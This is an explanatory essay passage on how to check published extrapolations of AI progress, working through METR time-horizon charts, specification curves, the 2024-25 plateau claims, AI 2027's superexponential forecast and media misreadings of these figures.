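The explanation could still be wrong, because research might have become harder so quickly in the twentieth century that growth would have stopped accelerating anyway. Davidson checked this in several growth models and found that continued population feedback would have kept growth accelerating, even with ideas as hard to find as they have been. He puts about 75% on population growth being the ultimate source of the recent steady growth in income per person, though this is a judgement about models that are difficult to test. Forecasters can still use it by watching whether AI systems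 start to replace workers and researchers across most of the economy.

If they do, the older data become relevant again, but only as evidence about the mechanism. The 2047 date assumes that the old loop never broke. A new loop would start from whatever size the economy had reached by then, and its speed would depend on how cheaply companies could build AI systems and how much research those systems could do, neither of which can be inferred from population estimates for ancient Rome.

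## Judging a published extrapolation of AI progress

Most people meet a trend extrapolation as a finished chart in a paper, a company report or a news story. They rarely have the data, but two points read off the chart are enough for a rough check. If a quantity rises from y₁ to y₂ over a time Δ, its doubling time is

T = Δ / log₂(y₂ / y₁)

Six checks cover most of what can go wrong.

1. Find the first and last dates. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's own version of ECI since August 2025, while Epoch AI measures 14 points a year since late 2024. That looks like a speed-up, but the periods differ and so do the benchmarks, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) points out. OpenAI also warns that its models score higher on its own version than on the original, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже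 самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).
2. Look for missing points. When OpenAI charted its agents' success rates in September 2026, it left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If agents succeed at 40 tasks, fail at 40 and leave 20 in doubt, such a chart shows 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.
3. Check the scale and the pass mark. In Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts a time horizon of about an hour to around 15 minutes. On the same curve, a 95% requirement would leave about three minutes.
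4. Ask who chose the break date, and whether they chose it before or after seeing the points.
5. Move the start date and drop the newest point. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as insisting that its measurements are "extremely noisy", so a headline that depends on one model may not last. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, handled Claude Mythos Preview well. He treated it as a possible fluke and said in advance that an 80% time horizon of about 6 hours would be the thing to watch for. The figure came out at about 4.
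6. Ask what is supposed to continue. Todd's figures for the revenue of leading AI companies show growth of 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total would have sped up even if neither company had, simply because Anthropic's share was rising. That effect runs out once Anthropic makes up most of the total.

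### Specification curves

An author can try far more alternatives than a reader can and publish the results as a specification curve, a method that the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed. The author lists every choice that a competent critic could defend, runs the analysis under every combination and plots the results from lowest to highest. Marks below the curve show which choices produced each result, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on a single choice.

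A small version for METR's chart estimates when models will reach a 50% time horizon of one working month. It combines three start years for the data, METR's old and new tasks, and two choices of model from which to extend the line.

| Fit | Doubling time in days | Extended from Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) | Extended from Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, new tasks | 196.5 | July 2028 | February 2028 |
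| Since 2019, old tasks | 195.8 | July 2028 | February 2028 |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165.3 | February 2028 | October 2027 |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 130.8 | September 2027 | June 2027 |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 108.9 | May 2027 | March 2027 |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 88.6 | February 2027 | January 2027 |

The twelve dates run from January 2027 to July 2028, with a median around the end of September 2027. Starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 moves the date by 11 to 18 months. Changing the tasks moves it by six months at most, and changing the starting model moves it by about five. Debate about this forecast should therefore focus mostly on the start year.

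The spread is not a probability distribution. The two fits to data since 2019 are nearly identical, so one view is counted twice, and an author could move the median towards a preferred answer by adding more near-copies. All twelve versions also extend a straight line on a logarithmic plot. A fuller set of versions would include S-curves and superexponential growth, and its range would be much wider.

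### The plateau claims of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Many people concluded that AI progress had stalled. The evidence came from insiders' accounts of unreleased models, so outsiders had no series of dated results to check.

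About pretraining, the reports have held up rather well. In November 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its models, and Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The larger GPT-4.5 was the exception, and steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Zvi doubts it, but OpenAI accepts that it tested the models on a small amount of text.)

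The claim that AI in general had hit a wall was mistaken. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models two months before the November 2024 headlines, and these improved through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which the reports about pretraining did not cover. Public scores had been flat from March 2023 to early 2024, but Epoch AI later dated the start of faster growth in ECI to April 2024, seven months before the headlines. Nobody could have looked this up at the time, because ECI did not exist yet.

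More public data was available when people reacted to GPT-5 in August 2025, though many of the commentators who called the model a disappointment were comparing it with their own expectations. *tdko's shortform* (tdko, 2025) gives METR's 50% time horizons at the time: 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. GPT-4's horizon was about 5 minutes on the same tasks. With these figures, the formula above gives three quite different growth rates.

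| GPT-5 compared with | Days between releases | Growth in time horizon | Doubling time in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 877 | 27-fold | 184 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 113 | 1.5-fold | 197 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 29 | 1.25-fold | 92 |

None of these comparisons shows a plateau. The first two do suggest a return from the fast trend since 2024 to the older one, which would have been a reasonable conclusion in August 2025. The name probably added to the impression of a plateau, because people expected a leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But OpenAI had released o1 and o3 in between, so users had already seen much of the gain. More frequent releases make each step smaller even if the trend is unchanged.

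Some sceptics have since changed their minds. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, writes that the podcaster Rob Wiblin thought the data showed a slump and later admitted he was wrong. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked people who used METR's chart to justify short timelines. It now has a note from 2026: "It looks like I was wrong!"

### A projection of 5,000 times GPT-4

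*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, from February 2026, has the opposite fault. It argues that societies should reform their economic systems before developing advanced AI, and it supports the urgency of reform with a chart of METR's time horizons at 80% success, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The paper extends this trend to 2030 and projects AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4" and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

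The first check matters here because the fit starts in 2019. A 200-fold increase is 7.6 doublings, which take about 53 months at the paper's pace. The next table applies faster doubling times to the same 53 months, starting from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

| Doubling time | Growth over GPT-5 by early 2030 | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 200-fold | 83 hours (half a working month) |
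| 4 months | 10,600-fold | 2.2 working years |
| 3 months | 234,000-fold | 49 working years |

The paper gives a single line, but it should give a range, because changing the start year can change the forecast by a factor of more than a thousand. The pace it projected also proved too slow almost immediately. Doubling every seven months from 25 minutes would have given 55 minutes in April 2026, when Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours, though METR changed its tasks in between, which may explain some of the difference. The forecast in the last row also can't be checked, because nobody could test a model on work that takes a person 49 years.

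The word "capable" is harder to defend than the growth rate. The 5,000-fold increase is in the length of a task, from about one minute to about two working weeks. Few people would say that someone who can run 42 kilometres is 420 times as fit as someone who gives up after 100 metres. On ECI, where about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, the same forecast is a rise of 38 points above GPT-5, which does not sound alarming.

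The paper does say, in one sentence, that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. Its economic argument requires only fast growth, not this particular multiple. It would have been better to give a task length and a range of dates for reaching it.

### AI 2027's superexponential curve

*AI 2027*, the scenario published in April 2025, has AI agents speeding up AI research in 2027 and superintelligence arriving by early 2028. The blog post that launched it, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". One of the forecasts behind the scenario used a superexponential curve for time horizons, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time T, then n doublings take

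T(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10T(1 − 0.9^n)

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the horizon becomes infinite after 10T. If the first doubling takes T = 4.5 months, this happens after 45 months.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecast. A central objection was that with this curve the starting point hardly matters. If the target is ten doublings away, the curve reaches it in 29 months. If today's models were a million times worse, the target would be thirty doublings away, and the curve would still reach it in 43 months. Ordinary exponential growth would take 45 months in the first case and 135 in the second. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and little on measurements of actual models.

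Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, accepted some of titotal's corrections but still defended a superexponential shape. One argument for that shape is that an AI able to do any task a person can do, however long, has an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the curve must reach infinity at some date. This argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the speeding up has already begun or that 10% is the right figure.

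A more concrete argument is that long projects consist of shorter ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes many large software projects as collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. A year's work might be 26 two-week tasks. An agent that succeeds at each with 80% probability finishes all of them only 0.3% of the time. But if it notices every failure and can make up to three attempts at each task, its chance on each rises to 99.2% and its chance of finishing the year's work to 81%. Success on long projects therefore depends on whether agents recognise their own mistakes. A reader who commented on Todd's article also doubts that long projects are just a series of shorter ones, since a junior developer who handles multi-week tasks well isn't necessarily ready to plan and guide a project of several years.

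By August 2025 the curve looked wrong. tdko noted that it put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 was at 25 minutes, and doubted that any model would be eight times better within months. No model reached 4 hours in 2025, but Mythos Preview did in April 2026, so the curve was only a few months early. Extrapolating from GPT-5 with a seven-month doubling time would have given July 2027, about 15 months too late. This is evidence for fast growth but not for the superexponential shape, because steady doubling every two and a half months would also lead from GPT-5's horizon to Mythos Preview's.

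The group led by Daniel Kokotajlo has moved its forecast dates a long way in both directions. Its December 2025 model put automated coding in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, about four years later than before, according to 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. The new model allowed for shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. In a post reproduced in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, Kokotajlo said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that the group had expected later dates than 2027 even when it published the scenario.

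After METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, according to a quote in Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The group now thinks that, if METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo had put the chance of such an acceleration at only about 4%. Zvi agrees that the date should be earlier but thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is below one half.

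The change relies heavily on METR's estimate that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If they are right, the acceleration can last only as long as budgets keep growing faster, so there is much less reason to expect a curve that runs to infinity.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

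All these curves are based on test tasks. In November 2026, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared them with records of real work. His horizons at 80% success are 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. METR-style horizons estimated from ECI scores are roughly six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long). The original *AI 2027* curve is more than 100 times too high.

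Some of this gap may come from differences in the expertise of the people being timed. METR's human times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam reports an estimate that an expert in the relevant field can be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' figures describe such experts, the gap could shrink to a factor of three or four. Naam also raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools, so the figure is partly a judgement.

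OpenAI's published success rates for March and October 2026 provide a check on his claim that progress is much slower than forecast. The rates rose from 23% to 46% on two- to four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. Fitting a METR-style curve to these rates, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives the following horizons.

| Success rate required | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
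|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Only the 80% horizon grew slowly. The 50% horizon on real work doubled about every five months, a rate between METR's older and newer trends. The 80% figures are also fragile, because they are far shorter than the tasks of two hours or more that determine this curve. If the October success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would hardly change.

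Neither row measures only the models' ability. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code to serve models to users. If researchers moved a fifth of all their requests from writing serving code to monitoring training runs, the overall success rate would rise by 11 percentage points even if the models stayed the same. If they instead gave agents harder jobs of the same length, the figures would understate progress.

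OpenAI's September data shouldn't be used to extend this series backwards either, because over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in that data involved at least one human intervention. The November figures cover only what agents finish on their own. This difference also helps explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an automated "research intern" for tasks of a few days, since it meant well-defined tasks under human direction.

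Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) supports Naam's caution about the present. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts. But Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show how fast the 9 minutes are growing. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of ordinary work, but it gives us little reason to forecast slow growth.

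### How the METR chart reached news and markets

METR published its chart in March 2025, and it soon spread far beyond specialists. Todd's introduction for a wider audience, *The most important graph in AI right*, described many of the tasks as "real-world" challenges. But METR had listed five ways its tasks differ from real ones. For example, a program can score METR's tasks, no other people or agents interfere, and a single mistake has serious consequences in only a few of them.

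The most common misreading was that the chart predicted human-level AI within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* traces this to a sentence about automating many month-long software tasks within that time. The sentence began with the condition that the results generalise to real-world software tasks, but many readers dropped the condition and the word "software". On METR's messiness scale of 0 to 16, its longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR later found that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

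A 2026 New York Times article, reprinted in The Indian Express, described investors studying the chart for signs that the AI boom was fading or speeding up. It said that it was perhaps only a slight exaggeration to claim the chart was holding up the global stock market. But it offered no evidence from share prices, and investors could also look at company revenues. The article described the time horizon as the length of task that an agent completes "reliably", although at the headline threshold the agent fails half the time. It also said that Moore's yearly doubling held up for more than 50 years, but Moore replaced it with a doubling every two years in 1975.

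The article did keep other caveats: that the tasks cover only programming and AI research, and that developers in a METR trial were 19% slower with AI tools while believing they were about 20% faster. METR later estimated a real speed-up of about 20%.

Writers can also get a figure's units wrong when they repeat it. Twyman writes that Anthropic's revenue grew 8,400% over five months, then explains that it would be 85 times larger after a year. Growing by 8,400% means becoming 85 times larger, so 8,400% is the annual rate, and the growth over five months was far smaller. He does pass on Wiblin's useful test of such a rate, which is to extend it until the result is absurd. At this rate, Anthropic's revenue would equal the output of the whole world in early 2028.

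Critics of the chart can also overreach. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that it reveals almost nothing of substance. He points out that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He also notes that METR had only about three human times per task, mostly from people in its own professional network, and paid them by the hour, which could reward working slowly. These are serious objections to reading the vertical axis literally. They matter less for the doubling time, which hardly changes if all the human times are too long by the same factor. METR also found fairly similar trends on messier and tidier tasks.

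An error that grows over time would be more damaging. Witkin estimates that about a third of the tasks from the main set have public solutions, which newer models may have seen more often in training. *How to game the METR plot* adds that one important stretch of the chart is based on only 14 tasks, and that developers who know what those tasks involve can train on similar ones. Either effect could make the line steeper without a matching gain in ordinary work.

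METR has since narrowed its paper's title from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025).
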